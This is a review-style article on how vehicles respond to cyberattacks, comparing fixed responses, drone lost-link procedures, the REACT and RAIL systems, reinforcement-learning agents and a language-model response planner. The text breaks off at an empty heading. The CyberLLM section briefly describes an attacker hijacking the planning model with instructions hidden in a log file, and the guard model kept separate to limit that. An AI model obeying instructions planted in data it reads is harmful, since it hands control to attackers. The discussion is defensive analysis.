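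A detector on the dashboard computer raised critical alerts. The VSOC's database showed that the truck was moving in the dark and linked the computer to a headlight threat with the highest risk rating, 5. The analyst first activated an observation response, which made the truck send log messages it had been holding back. The messages showed frequent connections to two unfamiliar addresses, and the status data showed that the headlight controller had stopped. The analyst then activated a containment response, and the firewall cut the truck's external communication. The database recorded no new traffic to the attacker's server.

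The missing traffic is good evidence of success only if the truck could still report to the VSOC after the cut. Cutting the connection also would not restart the headlight controller; Grimm lists restarting it as a separate action. The controller had crashed before the analyst intervened, so the trial is better evidence that analysts can contain an attack than that they can prevent its first effects.

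Grimm describes the response software as an initial prototype. The trial used a logging change and a firewall block, which are much easier to reverse than stopping a vehicle. The software can report that it carried out an action but doesn't check whether the action ended the attack. Grimm also suggests requiring more than one proof of identity to activate a response. This would be sensible, because anyone who took over an analyst's account could otherwise send harmful commands to many vehicles.

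### What drones do when they lose contact

Drones offer much more practical experience with fixed responses. When the radio link to the pilot fails, a drone typically returns to its take-off point, hovers or lands. 123ATC's *LOST LINK PROCEDURE*, copied from the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) glossary, calls these measures "preprogrammed or predetermined" and requires terminating the flight if nobody can establish a link. Angle of Attack's *LOST LINK (LL)* reproduces the glossary's definition of a lost link, which also covers cases where the pilot can't control the aircraft for other reasons.

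The drone maker Skydio describes a typical sequence in its support material. When the connection drops, the pilot sees an alert and the aircraft immediately begins its return procedure by trying to reconnect while a timer runs. The operator can set the timer's length. The delay allows a brief interruption to end before the drone changes course.

Air traffic controllers also need to know what a drone will do. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, from a George Mason University project with the research organisation MITRE, noted that drones were less predictable for controllers because manufacturers and operators used different procedures. The FAA notice *5-2-9 UNMANNED AIRCRAFT SYSTEMS (UAS) LOST LINK* (2016) later added lost-link procedures to the controllers' own rules. A fixed response is therefore predictable only to people who know which one the vehicle uses, and other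 drivers usually won't know.

A response fixed in advance can work well. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reports that a control station lost power after somebody disconnected a laptop. The aircraft flew in a holding pattern until its crew restored emergency communications and brought it back to base.

In other cases the drone lacked information that the procedure needed. During a police search in 2021, a pilot tried to activate the return function, but the drone had not received a satellite position before the flight and so had not recorded its take-off point. It drifted in the wind and landed by itself about 5 kilometres away, according to the AAIB. The AAIB found that another drone could not return on command later that year because magnetic interference had left it without a heading.

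The surroundings can also make a correctly programmed return dangerous. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 14* (2025), from CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, mentions a drone that climbed into overhead power lines, apparently after its return function started. In London in 2018, strong wind pushed a drone off its position. The AAIB reports that the resulting warning and the automatic attempt to return together triggered a software error, and the drone began to land away from its starting point and hit a tree.

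Sometimes the response doesn't happen. AAIB summaries from late 2024 include a Skydio drone that did not carry out its programmed return and an eBee X that flew out of sight with its return function set. Resuming normal operation can also be difficult. In another CHIRP report, a drone had several radio faults and flew to a pre-programmed rally point, where it began to land. The pilot switched it back to its original mission, and more errors and unexpected mode changes quickly followed.

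These cases show how a fixed response can fail, but not how often, since a successful return is less likely to lead to an accident report. Drones also differ from cars because a drone that loses its link has usually lost its pilot and needs to respond on its own, whereas a car that loses its mobile connection may still have a driver. A missing radio signal is also much easier to detect than a forged message on a CAN bus, so a car's response has an additional source of error.

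Drone operators sometimes also let people decide when to carry out a fixed response. When a test aircraft over Salisbury Plain lost control in December 2025 and left its permitted area, its operators terminated the flight only after confirming that it was over safe ground, according to the AAIB. Termination was the fixed response, and delaying it made it safer. Grimm's design divides the work in the same way, which is possible only while people can still reach the vehicle.

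### Arguments for and against

The main advantage of a fixed response is that people can examine and test it before anyone drives the car. Foo and colleagues found such systems generally easy to understand and deploy. If analysts can combine responses, however, the combinations need testing too. Two actions may interact badly even if each is safe alone, much as the warning and the automatic return did in the London accident, and Grimm's 18 containment actions form 153 pairs. A manufacturer could approve only certain combinations, though analysts would then have less freedom to fit the response to the attack.

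Speed is a weaker argument for fixing responses in advance. A vehicle can respond quickly under a fixed rule because it doesn't need to compare options, but REACT's slowest method took only about 30 milliseconds on average to select a response. Waiting for a person usually takes far longer, and Grimm's design still includes that wait.

An old objection to fixed responses is that nobody can list every attack in advance. Stakhanova, Basu and Wong argued in *A taxonomy of intrusion response systems* (2007) that the speed and complexity of attacks called for dynamic responses. Foo and colleagues write that fixed response tables work well if the system's workload is predictable and engineers can list the attacks, but badly if new services and vulnerabilities keep appearing. Cars partly fit both descriptions. Their internal networks change little and carry regular traffic, but newer models can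 receive new software and move services between computers.

Engineers can partly answer this objection by grouping attacks by their result, as REACT does. Hamad and colleagues distinguish five results: altered information, altered timing, disclosure of information, unavailability and altered behaviour. They list restarting a device as an option for all five, but a safe mode only for unavailability and altered behaviour. A response chosen by result may be crude, though, because a restart doesn't remove the flaw that let the attacker in.

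A response may also suit the attack but be wrong for the driving conditions. Engineers can add conditions to a rule, such as AUTOSAR's rules for parked vehicles, but they have to think of the right ones, and the car needs reliable data to check them. An analyst can deal with situations that nobody anticipated, but is slower and depends on a connection. Driving conditions matter little when the response is to discard a stale message, which is about as safe at any speed, but they matter much more when the response is to stop the car.

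Finally, an attacker can buy the same model and learn how it reacts, perhaps to provoke the reaction. Knowing the response doesn't necessarily defeat it, because a firewall blocks an address whether or not the attacker expects it to, but it does let the attacker prepare. In Grimm's trial the attacker sent commands from outside, so cutting the connection ended the attacker's control. An attacker who expected the cut could have installed a program that kept crashing the headlight controller without further commands. The analyst would then need another approved response, such as shutting down the dashboard computer. An attacker who knew when the block would end could also wait for the vehicle to reconnect.

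## Responses the vehicle selects for itself

Software that selects the response during the attack could account for the car's speed and try another measure if the first fails. Engineers would then decide how the software selects a response instead of what the car does in each case, and their decisions would be harder to check.

Researchers have built such software in two forms. REACT chooses measures for the car's computers and networks, such as restarting an ECU or blocking a connection. RAIL instead corrects the driving software's steering and speed commands.

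### How REACT compares responses

Hamad and colleagues released REACT in January 2024 and found no earlier vehicle system complete enough to compare it with. The software can run on the central gateway, which gives it a view of the whole vehicle but makes the gateway a single point of failure. It can also run on every ECU if each has enough computing power and they all share a protocol for exchanging responses.

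When the detector reports the result of an attack, REACT looks up the responses that fit. Its table has seven to ten specific responses for each of the five results, plus 14 general ones, so REACT starts with 21 to 24 candidates. If an attack leaks data, for example, the car could isolate a network, change the firewall or set up a decoy system to keep the attacker busy. The general responses include dropping messages, killing a process, notifying the operations centre and doing nothing. Some entries seem unrealistic for a car, including the decoy, which Grimm rejected as unsuitable for vehicles.

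REACT then rates the attack. It starts from HEAVENS, a method that engineers use during design to estimate how bad a threat would be. HEAVENS adds up ratings for safety (S), money (F), operation (O) and privacy (P). Hamad and colleagues added a fifth rating for the vehicle's surroundings (E) and gave each rating a weight, so the impact is

I = w₁S + w₂F + w₃O + w₄P + w₅E

Each rating is 0, 1, 10 or 100, for no, low, medium or high impact. In the prototype, E depends only on speed. It is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30, 10 from 50 and 100 from 75 km/h.

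Every response has a benefit b and a cost c. The benefit uses the same four ratings as HEAVENS, this time for what the response would achieve. The cost combines the loss of availability (A) with the loss of performance (Q):

b = w₁S + w₂F + w₃O + w₄P

c = w₆A + w₇Q

REACT can use a response only if its cost is below the attack's impact (c < I), and it carries out one response at a time. Hamad and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the response. Two use linear programming, which finds the best option within given limits. One of these picks the allowed response with the highest benefit, and the other picks the one with the lowest cost. The third method, simple additive weighting, converts cost and benefit to a common scale and adds them up.

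The cost rule is sensible, since a car shouldn't shut down its engine because an attacker has read the driver's playlist. But security experts have to assign the ratings in advance, and the scale depends on a judgement about what matters. HEAVENS originally allowed up to 1,000 points each for safety and money but only 100 each for operation and privacy. Hamad and colleagues thought this overemphasised safety and money, so they put all four on the same scale. In their prototype every weight is either one or zero, which means a severe loss of privacy can score as high as a severe danger to life. They write that safety and operation usually matter more in a car than money and privacy, so a manufacturer would need to choose weights that reflect this.

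### Two feedback loops

REACT first picks the best response and then checks whether the car can carry it out. A car with only one sensor, for example, can't switch to a second. If the check fails, REACT removes that response from the list and chooses again. This inner loop always ends, because "No action" is always possible. REACT chooses it last because it has the highest cost and no benefit.

The outer loop starts after the car has responded. REACT waits for a set time and has the detector check whether the attack has stopped. If the attack continues, REACT lowers every benefit rating of the failed response by one step, from 100 to 10, from 10 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the response worked, REACT restores any ratings it had lowered earlier and makes small random changes to the weights.

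In the journal version, Hamad et al. (2024) acknowledge that the experts' values may be wrong and could lead to an undesired response. They expect the outer loop to compensate, but it can do so only partly, because it lowers the benefit of responses that fail and never raises a cost that the experts set too low. A restart that ends the attack but leaves the driver without a needed function for several seconds would still count as a success.

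An attacker might also exploit the outer loop by keeping the detector's alarm going after an effective response, which could make the response look like a failure. REACT would then cut that response's benefit to about a tenth and might switch to a weaker one.

### The same attack at two speeds

In an invented example, all weights are 1, and an attack has a safety rating of 100 and an operational rating of 1, so it scores 101 before REACT accounts for speed. The car has two possible responses. Safe mode has a benefit of 101. Its cost is 110 because it takes away most functions (A = 100) and slows the rest (Q = 10). Restarting the affected ECU has a benefit of 21 (from ratings of 10, 10 and 1) and a cost of 20. The software picks the allowed response with the highest benefit.

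| | At 70 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact of the attack** | 101 + 10 = 111 | 101 + 1 = 102 |
| **Safe mode (benefit 101, cost 110)** | Allowed | Too costly |
| **Restart (benefit 21, cost 20)** | Allowed | Allowed |
| **First choice** | Safe mode | Restart |
| **Choice after safe mode has failed once** | Restart | Restart |

REACT permits more drastic responses the faster the car is going, because speed raises the impact of the attack, and with it the limit on a response's cost, but not the cost itself. If safe mode brings the car to a stop, this is probably the wrong way round, because stopping is usually easier at 40 km/h than at higher speeds. Engineers could correct this by making the cost depend on speed too, or by adding a condition to safe mode.

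Small changes in the ratings can greatly affect which response the car chooses. In the example, the car switches to safe mode at exactly 50 km/h, where E jumps from 1 to 10. If an expert had rated safe mode's loss of performance one step higher, at 100, its cost would be 200 and the car would use it only at 75 km/h or above.

One reported failure reduces safe mode's benefit from 101 to 10, and the car then selects the restart at both speeds. If the restart also fails, its benefit falls to 2. At 70 km/h the car would then return to safe mode, which has already failed once. At 40 km/h it would repeat the restart, because safe mode's cost is still too high.

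Success changes much less. If the benefit weights vary by 20%, safe mode still scores at least 81 points and the restart at most 25, so the car would still choose safe mode at 70 km/h, as REACT did in one of its two test scenarios.

### What the REACT tests measured

Hamad and colleagues tested REACT in two attack scenarios on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer whose processor they consider close to the more powerful chips in cars. In the first, a manipulated input to the front camera disturbs the acceleration control of a car travelling at 70 km/h. In the second, an attacker obtains data from the infotainment gateway of a stationary car, which was the first step in a real attack. To see the full ranking of responses, they made every precondition fail, so that the software kept proposing the next response.

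REACT took about 4 milliseconds to list the candidate responses, and the slowest selection method took about 30 milliseconds more. A car at 70 km/h covers about 60 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, so the calculation itself is unlikely to cause a harmful delay. The linear programming methods needed about 19 megabytes of memory and additive weighting about 11.

Additive weighting was the fastest method but sometimes chose a response whose cost exceeded the attack's impact. In the invented example, if benefit counts for 60% of the score and cost for 40%, safe mode scores 0.67 and the restart 0.52 at any speed, so the method chooses safe mode even at 40 km/h, where it is too costly. Hamad and colleagues had added a cost limit based on the attack's impact, but in the infotainment scenario the method still chose responses above the limit, and they rejected it for use without human involvement. They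 recommend maximising benefit for the first response and minimising cost for follow-up measures such as notifying the operations centre.

At 0, 50 and 100 km/h, the camera attack had impact scores of 200, 210 and 300, and the infotainment attack had scores of 120, 130 and 220. Despite these differences, each method chose the same response to a given attack at all three speeds. Hamad and colleagues attribute this to the high impact of both attacks and expect speed to matter more in milder cases. That is plausible, and the invented example shows that the formulas allow it, but a fixed table with one row per attack would have given the same first choices in these tests.

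The tests also left out detection and the effect of the responses. Hamad and colleagues assumed that the detector was reliable and that false alarms did not need handling. To test the outer loop, they declared the response successful in all five rounds of one series and unsuccessful in all five rounds of another. They did not measure whether a restart or safe mode would have stopped either attack, and they had not yet built the software that would carry out responses on each ECU. The results are good evidence that a small computer can compare responses quickly enough, but they do not show whether the responses it selects would protect a car.

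A response may be calculated correctly but from incomplete information. Hamad et al. note that REACT relies on the detector to identify the attack's source, target and type. They point to newer detectors that can provide some of these details, and call for tests that combine real vehicle hardware with data from both normal driving and attacks.

A later paper, *SMART VEHICLE CYBERSECURITY*, combines additive weighting with linear programming so that the software ranks responses quickly but stays within limits such as the cost rule. The combination selected a response 32% faster than the separate methods, with 12% better decision accuracy. The speed gain has little practical value, since 32% of REACT's 30 milliseconds is only about 10 milliseconds. Better accuracy would matter more, but the hard part of the problem is deciding which responses are correct, and accuracy depends on someone having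 done that.

### Correcting the steering instead of the computers

REACT can act only on an attack that the detector has reported. RAIL, which Wasif and colleagues published in January 2026, reacts to signs of danger in the driving itself, whatever caused them. It checks three signals ten times a second, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The steering signal rises when the car's actual path curves differently from the planned one, as it might if somebody were injecting steering commands.
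- The proximity signal rises as the time until a collision shrinks.
- The lidar signal rises when the readings look unlike those recorded in normal conditions. Lidar measures distances with laser beams, and the simulated car has 72 of them.

RAIL combines the signals r₁, r₂ and r₃ into a risk score R. With the weights from the tests, the formula is

R = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

The system intervenes when R exceeds 0.3. If all three signals are at 0.5, R is 0.42, so several moderate warnings can together trigger an intervention. Wasif and colleagues chose this type of formula partly so that a single strong anomaly would raise the score. But the steering and lidar signals can each contribute at most 0.3, so only proximity can exceed the threshold alone. A steering signal of 0.8 gives a score of 0.24 by itself and needs a proximity signal of about 0.2 to reach 0.3. RAIL might therefore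 do nothing about a fairly clear sign of tampering on an empty road, which may be acceptable if there is nothing nearby to hit, but less so on a mountain road.

#### Choosing and blending a correction

Once the score is high enough, RAIL picks a protective adjustment from a small set that includes limiting the steering, braking more and capping the speed. Each adjustment has its own learned weights for the three signals. RAIL multiplies the signals by these weights, adds up the results, and is more likely to pick adjustments with higher totals. The choice remains partly random so that RAIL can test whether another option works better.

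After each intervention, RAIL updates the weights of the adjustment it used. It counts the adjustment as successful if no person takes over within a certain time, and it subtracts a small penalty for large corrections. Without the penalty, the simulated car's average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h. Using takeovers as feedback is more questionable, because if a distracted person misses a dangerous moment, RAIL still counts the adjustment as successful.

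The adjustment doesn't simply replace the driving software's command. RAIL blends the two:

u = (1 − α)a + αã

Here a is the original command, ã is the protective one, and α is the protective command's share of control, which grows with the risk. Suppose the original command is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the protective command is to brake at 2. With α at 0.25, the car accelerates at 0.25. With α at 0.5, it brakes at 0.5. RAIL also smooths the risk score and limits how fast control can shift, which should prevent sudden jerks but delays a full intervention.

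Blending commands works well for speed, where a value between two reasonable commands is usually reasonable too. It is riskier for steering, because if one command would take the car to the left of an obstacle and the other to the right, the average could take it straight into the obstacle.

Whenever a person overrides the result, RAIL stores the moment and replays it more often than uneventful driving when training the driving software. The person therefore helps train the software as well as acting as a safeguard during the drive.

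### RAIL under attack

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with two kinds of attack that lasted five seconds and recurred every 30 seconds. In one, the attacker distorted the steering or acceleration commands by up to half of their full range. In the other, false lidar readings showed a nonexistent object four metres ahead of the car. They mainly compared RAIL with HAIM, in which a human expert corrects the driving software while it learns. They counted an attack as successful if the car hit something or left the road.

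| | RAIL | HAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected commands: successful attacks** | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| **Injected commands: drives with a human takeover** | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| **Injected commands: drives completed safely** | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| **False lidar object: successful attacks** | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| **False lidar object: drives with a human takeover** | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| **False lidar object: drives completed safely** | 0.80 | 0.77 |

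RAIL nearly halved the share of successful attacks in both tests, and people had to take over much less often. The share of drives completed safely improved far less. For HAIM under injected commands, the shares of successful attacks and safe drives add up to 1.27, so the two figures probably cover different sets of drives. The improvement in safe drives, from 0.62 to 0.68, is therefore the more cautious estimate of what RAIL achieved.

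The simulated attack was also easier for RAIL to correct because it changed commands after the driving software had produced them but before they reached RAIL's safety layer. An attacker with access to the CAN bus may be able to send messages directly to the steering or brakes, as in the Jeep case. RAIL's correction earlier in the chain would not change those forged messages, which might compete with the corrected command.

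The lidar test has a different weakness. The false object also raises the proximity signal, because the car can't directly tell that nothing is there, so RAIL may brake for an obstacle that doesn't exist. The attack then counts as a failure because the car avoids a collision in the simulator, but an attacker on a busy road may want the car to brake hard for no reason.

#### Learned against fixed adjustments

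RAIL's advantage over HAIM doesn't show that an autonomous response is better than an automated one, because HAIM is not an intrusion response system. Wasif and colleagues made a more relevant comparison by replacing RAIL's learned choice with fixed adjustments. This version had 1.10 safety violations (collisions or lane departures) per drive, against 0.75 for full RAIL. It also completed fewer drives (0.79 against 0.85) and drove more slowly.

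This is the most direct evidence so far that choosing a response during the drive can work better than fixing one in advance. But the results for full RAIL in this comparison match those for ordinary driving without attacks, so the test seems to show that learned adjustments help a car drive, not that they help it withstand an attack. The fixed version may also have been a weak baseline, since a careful engineer could write rules that brake for one signal and limit the steering for another, using much of the same information.

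Removing the signals one at a time supports the same conclusion. Violations rose to 1.02 and completed drives fell to 0.67 without the proximity signal, while violations rose only to 0.77 without the lidar signal. The proximity signal, an ordinary collision warning, was therefore the most useful part of RAIL in these drives. The lidar signal may well be more valuable during an actual attack, which this comparison did not include.

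The driving was also poor overall. In ordinary driving, the human expert completed every drive, with 0.03 violations per drive. RAIL had 25 times as many violations, at an average speed of about 23 km/h, and HAIM had almost the same number as RAIL (0.76). In CARLA, another simulator, RAIL completed slightly more drives than HAIM (0.41 against 0.38) but had more violations (12.38 against 11.25). RAIL may respond better to attacks, but its driving is not yet good enough for public roads.

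### Military vehicles without a link to base

A car that loses its connection can usually stop and wait for help, but a military vehicle may have to keep going. It may also have no connection by design, because radio signals would reveal its position. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* that such vehicles need to respond to attacks by themselves. Their test vehicle was the Milrem THeMIS, an uncrewed tracked vehicle that Ukraine has used to evacuate casualties and clear routes. A Moscow research centre has offered a reward for a captured THeMIS, which an opponent might study to find its weaknesses.

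Madsen and colleagues, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, illustrate the difficulty with a small light on the vehicle. If it blinks unusually, an attacker may be using it to send out data. Switching off the computer that controls the light would end the leak, but the vehicle could crash if other parts depend on the same computer.

Their agent uses reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulation, earns or loses points for the results, and gradually learns which action scores highest in each situation. The simulated attacker stops the vehicle by switching a component on or off, such as the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system. The agent has to restore the component so that the vehicle reaches its destination in time. It earns one point for each step in which the vehicle drives, another for leaving a moving vehicle alone, and 50 for arriving. It loses ten for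 interfering with a moving vehicle. This scheme strongly discourages responses when nothing is wrong, and a designer of car defences might want to copy it.

In the simulation, the agents did better than random choice, but not well. A drive without attacks would earn about 1,650 points if the agent never intervened. With a 10% chance of attack at each step, the better of the two learning methods averaged −108 points with three components and −262 with six. It needed an average of 1,587 and 1,742 steps, respectively, for an 800-step route, with a maximum of 1,800 steps allowed. The vehicle apparently stood still for about half the time or more.

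The researchers then ran the trained agents on a real THeMIS for two days. The agents' commands reached the vehicle, which switched between stopping and driving as intended. It also lurched, because attacks and responses followed each other so quickly that the tracks alternated between accelerating and braking. Madsen and colleagues did not measure how often the vehicle completed its mission, and they assumed that another system had already detected each attack. The trial shows that engineers can move an agent from a simple simulation to a real vehicle, which is useful in a field that has mostly stayed in simulators, but it gives little evidence of how well the agent defends the vehicle.

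#### Learning to defend a CAN bus

In *Intrusion Response System for In-Vehicle Networks*, Yoon, Soon and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to respond to attacks on ordinary cars. They presented the work at a military communications conference, and six of them later worked on RAIL. In their simulation, an attacker floods the CAN bus to disable the brakes, forges messages about engine speed or gear, or sends random messages that can stop the vehicle. The agent can limit the message rate, update software, block a sender through an access list or a network filter, check inputs more strictly, or do nothing.

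For each attack, the agent considers only the three or four options that make sense. Against forged messages, for example, it chooses between the access list, the filter and no defence. It loses points when attacks succeed and when it uses defences that use a lot of resources. Training also rewards variety, so that the agent doesn't settle on one response too early.

The learned agents reduced the share of successful attacks by up to 60% and increased the share of completed missions by up to 70%, compared with random defences or none. Agents with the shorter lists outperformed those that could choose any defence at any time, and the shorter lists cut training time for one of the two learning methods from 1,197 seconds to 778. A closed list that engineers have tailored to the attack can therefore improve an autonomous response as well as limit it.

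Random choice is easy to beat, though. The agent appears to base its decision only on whether there is an attack and which of three types it is. If so, engineers could list its best choices in a table with four rows. Comparing the agent with a sensible fixed table would have shown whether learning added anything. The success rate and cost of each defence were also assumptions of the simulation. The researchers assigned a low cost to software updates, although manufacturers need weeks or months to develop one.

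The same applies to the smaller of the Norwegian experiments, where three components that are either on or off give eight combinations, and an engineer could easily write the right action for each. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when there are too many combinations to write down, or when the best response depends on what the attacker does next. So far, the tests on vehicles have been too simple to show that advantage.

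### Language models that plan a response

Language models could in principle handle situations that no table or simulation included, because they have broad knowledge of computers and attacks. There is some evidence for this from ordinary computer networks. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that an agent built only on a language model, without further training, matched the best learned agent submitted to CAGE-2, a simulated contest in network defence. Unlike a vehicle, however, an office network doesn't move, and a poor response there seldom puts anyone in physical danger.

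*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives a language model limited freedom to choose a vehicle's response. Several scanners examine the vehicle's source code, its logs and the connections between its components. The model reads their findings and chooses no response or a soft, moderate or hard one. Fixed rules can make the response stronger, for instance if a stronger one worked in a similar past incident, but never weaker. If the system cannot read the model's answer, it chooses no response.

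A fixed playbook then supplies the main steps. The language model may add others, preferably ones that gather evidence or check whether a repair has worked, and its instructions forbid destructive actions. Before each step, a rule-based guard makes four checks:

- The objective is one that the system may pursue.
- The action fits that objective.
- All the information behind the action comes from authenticated sources.
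- The action changes data only in trusted places.

A second language model also checks whether the action serves the objective. It can block a step that the rules allow, but it can't override the rules. Petrovic and colleagues keep the two models separate so that an attacker who has manipulated the first, for example with instructions hidden in a log file, doesn't automatically control the second.

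This is a good division of labour, because the language model can suggest ideas without making the final decision. Two details are less convincing. None of the four checks covers speed, traffic or whether the driver needs the component in question. And when the guard refuses a step, the system plans again with a stronger response, which makes sense if the first plan was too weak but not if it was too risky.

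The published results only cover finding flaws in code. Petrovic and colleagues wrote nine vehicle programs with 47 deliberate vulnerabilities. Fixed rules found 16 of them (34%), and adding the language model raised this to 33 (70%), with no false findings in two clean programs. They used GPT-4o, from 2024, so a current model would probably find more. Finding flaws is useful before a car leaves the factory, but these results don't show that the model would choose a good response to an attack on the road, or choose it in time.

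The test setup also accessed GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. A car set up the same way would lose its language model whenever an attack cut its connection. A smaller model running in the vehicle would avoid this, but it would need to make equally good decisions with the computing power available there.

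## When the response does more harm than the attack

The alarm that triggers a response may be wrong, so a safe response is one whose result is acceptable whether the alarm is true or false. Safety depends on the situation as well as the action, because the same action can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. A restart that removes an intruder but disables the brakes for two seconds is unsafe on a steep hill, even if the alarm was true.

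Safety standards handle false alarms awkwardly. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. In ISO 26262, a standard for faults in vehicle electronics, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or something the engineers did not intend. A car that stops on a false alarm has arguably done what its engineers intended. The companion standard ISO 21448 fits better because it covers harm from incomplete specifications and technical limits. Both standards are mainly about crashes and injuries, so it is easy to overlook people elsewhere, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the stationary car.

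### An immediate stop in four places

Suppose a car whose brakes still work stops in its lane as soon as a detector reports forged steering messages.

| | If the alarm is true | If the alarm is false | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car park** | The car stops before the attacker can steer it into anyone. | The car blocks an aisle and annoys people. | Yes |
| **Motorway lane** | Stopping may be better than forged steering at speed, but traffic behind may hit the car. | The car becomes an obstacle in fast traffic for no reason. | No |
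| **Tunnel** | The attacker can no longer steer a moving car, but the occupants are stuck where rescue is difficult. | The occupants face the same danger for no benefit. | No |
| **Level crossing** | The car may be standing in front of a train. | The car may be standing in front of a train. | No |

On the motorway, the risk of stopping depends largely on the driver behind. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers about 46 metres before braking. If both cars then brake equally hard, the second hits the first unless the gap was at least that long. This risk might be justified, but only if the alarm is true. Stopping on a level crossing is a bad idea even during a real attack, unless the attacker was about to do something more dangerous than stopping the car on the tracks.

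Driverless taxis in San Francisco have shown how a protective stop can move risk onto other people. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency services reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Often a taxi had stopped, without crashing, in a situation it could not handle safely. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but they took up the crews' time and attention. On another occasion many taxis became stranded together on a street. The explanation at the time was that a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. None of these incidents involved a cyberattack, but a car that stops when it loses its connection would also stop if somebody jammed the signal.

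Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but not always. One robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath.

A car on a motorway could also slow down and drive on to the next exit. This is acceptable if the alarm is false, but perhaps not if an attacker is steering. Some situations therefore have no safe response in the sense defined here, and the car has to take the lesser risk. Which risk is smaller depends largely on how often the alarms are false.

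### The arithmetic of rare attacks

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 vehicles, each vehicle drives ten hours a day and produces one false alarm every 10,000 hours of driving. The fleet drives a million hours a day and produces 100 false alarms. If one vehicle is attacked each week and the detector catches it, the manufacturer gets 700 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm has about a 0.14% chance of being real.

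Each vehicle raises a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, so no single driver would think the detector unreliable. A manufacturer might not notice the problem either, because ten test cars driving ten hours a day for a month would have about a 74% chance of producing no false alarms.

At this ratio, a response does more good than harm only if it prevents more than 700 times as much harm when the alarm is true as it causes when the alarm is false. Discarding one message can meet that standard because a mistaken discard does almost no harm, but stopping in traffic probably can't. If one unnecessary stop in 1,000 caused a crash, the fleet's 36,500 false alarms a year would cause 36 or 37 crashes. There would be 52 real attacks in the same year, and the stops would have to prevent an equally serious crash in about 70% of them to offset that harm.

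The ratio changes if one attack hits many vehicles. If one attack a week hit 1,000 cars, there would be 1,000 true alarms a week and 700 false ones. But the true alarms would all come at once, and on the other days every alarm would still be false. A burst of alarms across a fleet is therefore much better evidence of an attack than a single alarm, although a faulty software update could also cause a burst.

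### Measured rates, and what they are worth

One false alarm in 10,000 hours is an optimistic assumption. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors on traffic from a real car whose wheels turned on a test bench. Each detector wrongly flagged between 384 and 966 of the 450,554 harmless messages, or 0.09% to 0.21%. The detector with the fewest false alarms missed about 25% of the malicious messages, while the other four missed about 11%.

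Even these small percentages would produce many false alarms because a car generates so much traffic. On a network carrying 1,000 messages a second, an assumed round figure, there would be roughly 3,100 to 7,700 false alarms an hour, tens of millions of times the rate in the invented fleet.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these detectors judge each message alone by its data bytes, ignoring its identifier and timing. A practical system would wait for several suspicious messages before acting. This would remove many isolated errors but delay the response, and it would help less if the detector misjudges the same harmless message every time it recurs. On the other hand, Hossain and Moriano shuffled the recorded messages before dividing them into training and test data. Since many CAN messages repeat, the detectors had probably already seen near-copies of the test messages, which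 makes the results look better than they would on a new drive.

#### The same detector in another car

In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five types of detector on seven public collections of vehicle data. Each did well on the data that its inventors had used, but often did much worse on other data. One neural network raised false alarms on 22% to 27% of the harmless data in one collection, depending on its settings, but on 0.3% to 2.3% in another. In the second collection, though, it detected at most 17% of the attack data.

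Koltai and colleagues tested another detector against identical attacks on data from an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. It scored 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault, on a scale that combines false alarms and missed attacks and where 100% is perfect. Because the attacks were the same, they think the cars' normal traffic explains the difference. They deliberately did little tuning for each vehicle, so a carmaker that tuned a detector to its own model would probably do better, at least until an update changed the traffic.

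Some of the data also make detection too easy. In one of the most widely used collections, the researchers recorded the attacks while the car was stationary and the normal traffic while it was moving. A detector could score well by learning to tell a stationary car from a moving one. Published scores may contain mistakes too. Koltai and colleagues left out a widely cited method by Olufowobi and colleagues after finding that a table in its paper appeared to swap two sets of results, which inflated the scores. Olufowobi and colleagues confirmed the inconsistency.

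Liu and colleagues rebuilt several detectors and compared them on electronics from a 2014 Toyota Corolla. Their network had only three ECUs, and they adjusted uncertain settings separately for each set of attacks, which isn't possible on the road, where the attack isn't known in advance. Even so, some detectors could not distinguish a mechanic's normal diagnostic messages from malicious ones, because neither follows a regular pattern. Liu and colleagues also warn that detectors with fixed thresholds may raise false alarms when the vehicle's condition changes greatly.

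None of these three evaluations gives a false-alarm rate per hour of ordinary driving, and the public recordings are far too short to supply one. One of the better collections has a little over 2.5 hours of normal driving. A detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still average one an hour. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm. Laboratory data are useful for comparing detectors and exposing weak ones, but they can't justify letting an alarm stop a car.

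### Forged warnings and real ones

The conflict is sharpest when the suspicious message is a safety warning. Connected cars can send each other warnings when they brake hard, and a car that acts on a forged warning may brake for no reason. If it ignores a real one, it may hit the vehicle ahead. A digital signature shows that a message came from an enrolled device, but a compromised car can still sign a false warning.

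*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) proposes a rule for these cases. When a warning is both suspicious and urgent, a roadside computer checks whether other vehicles have observed the same hazard. If at least one independent vehicle confirms it, the computer accepts the warning. Otherwise it drops the warning and alerts the car that asked. Medam has not tested the design, but the rule is precise enough to try on invented cases.

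#### One honest witness

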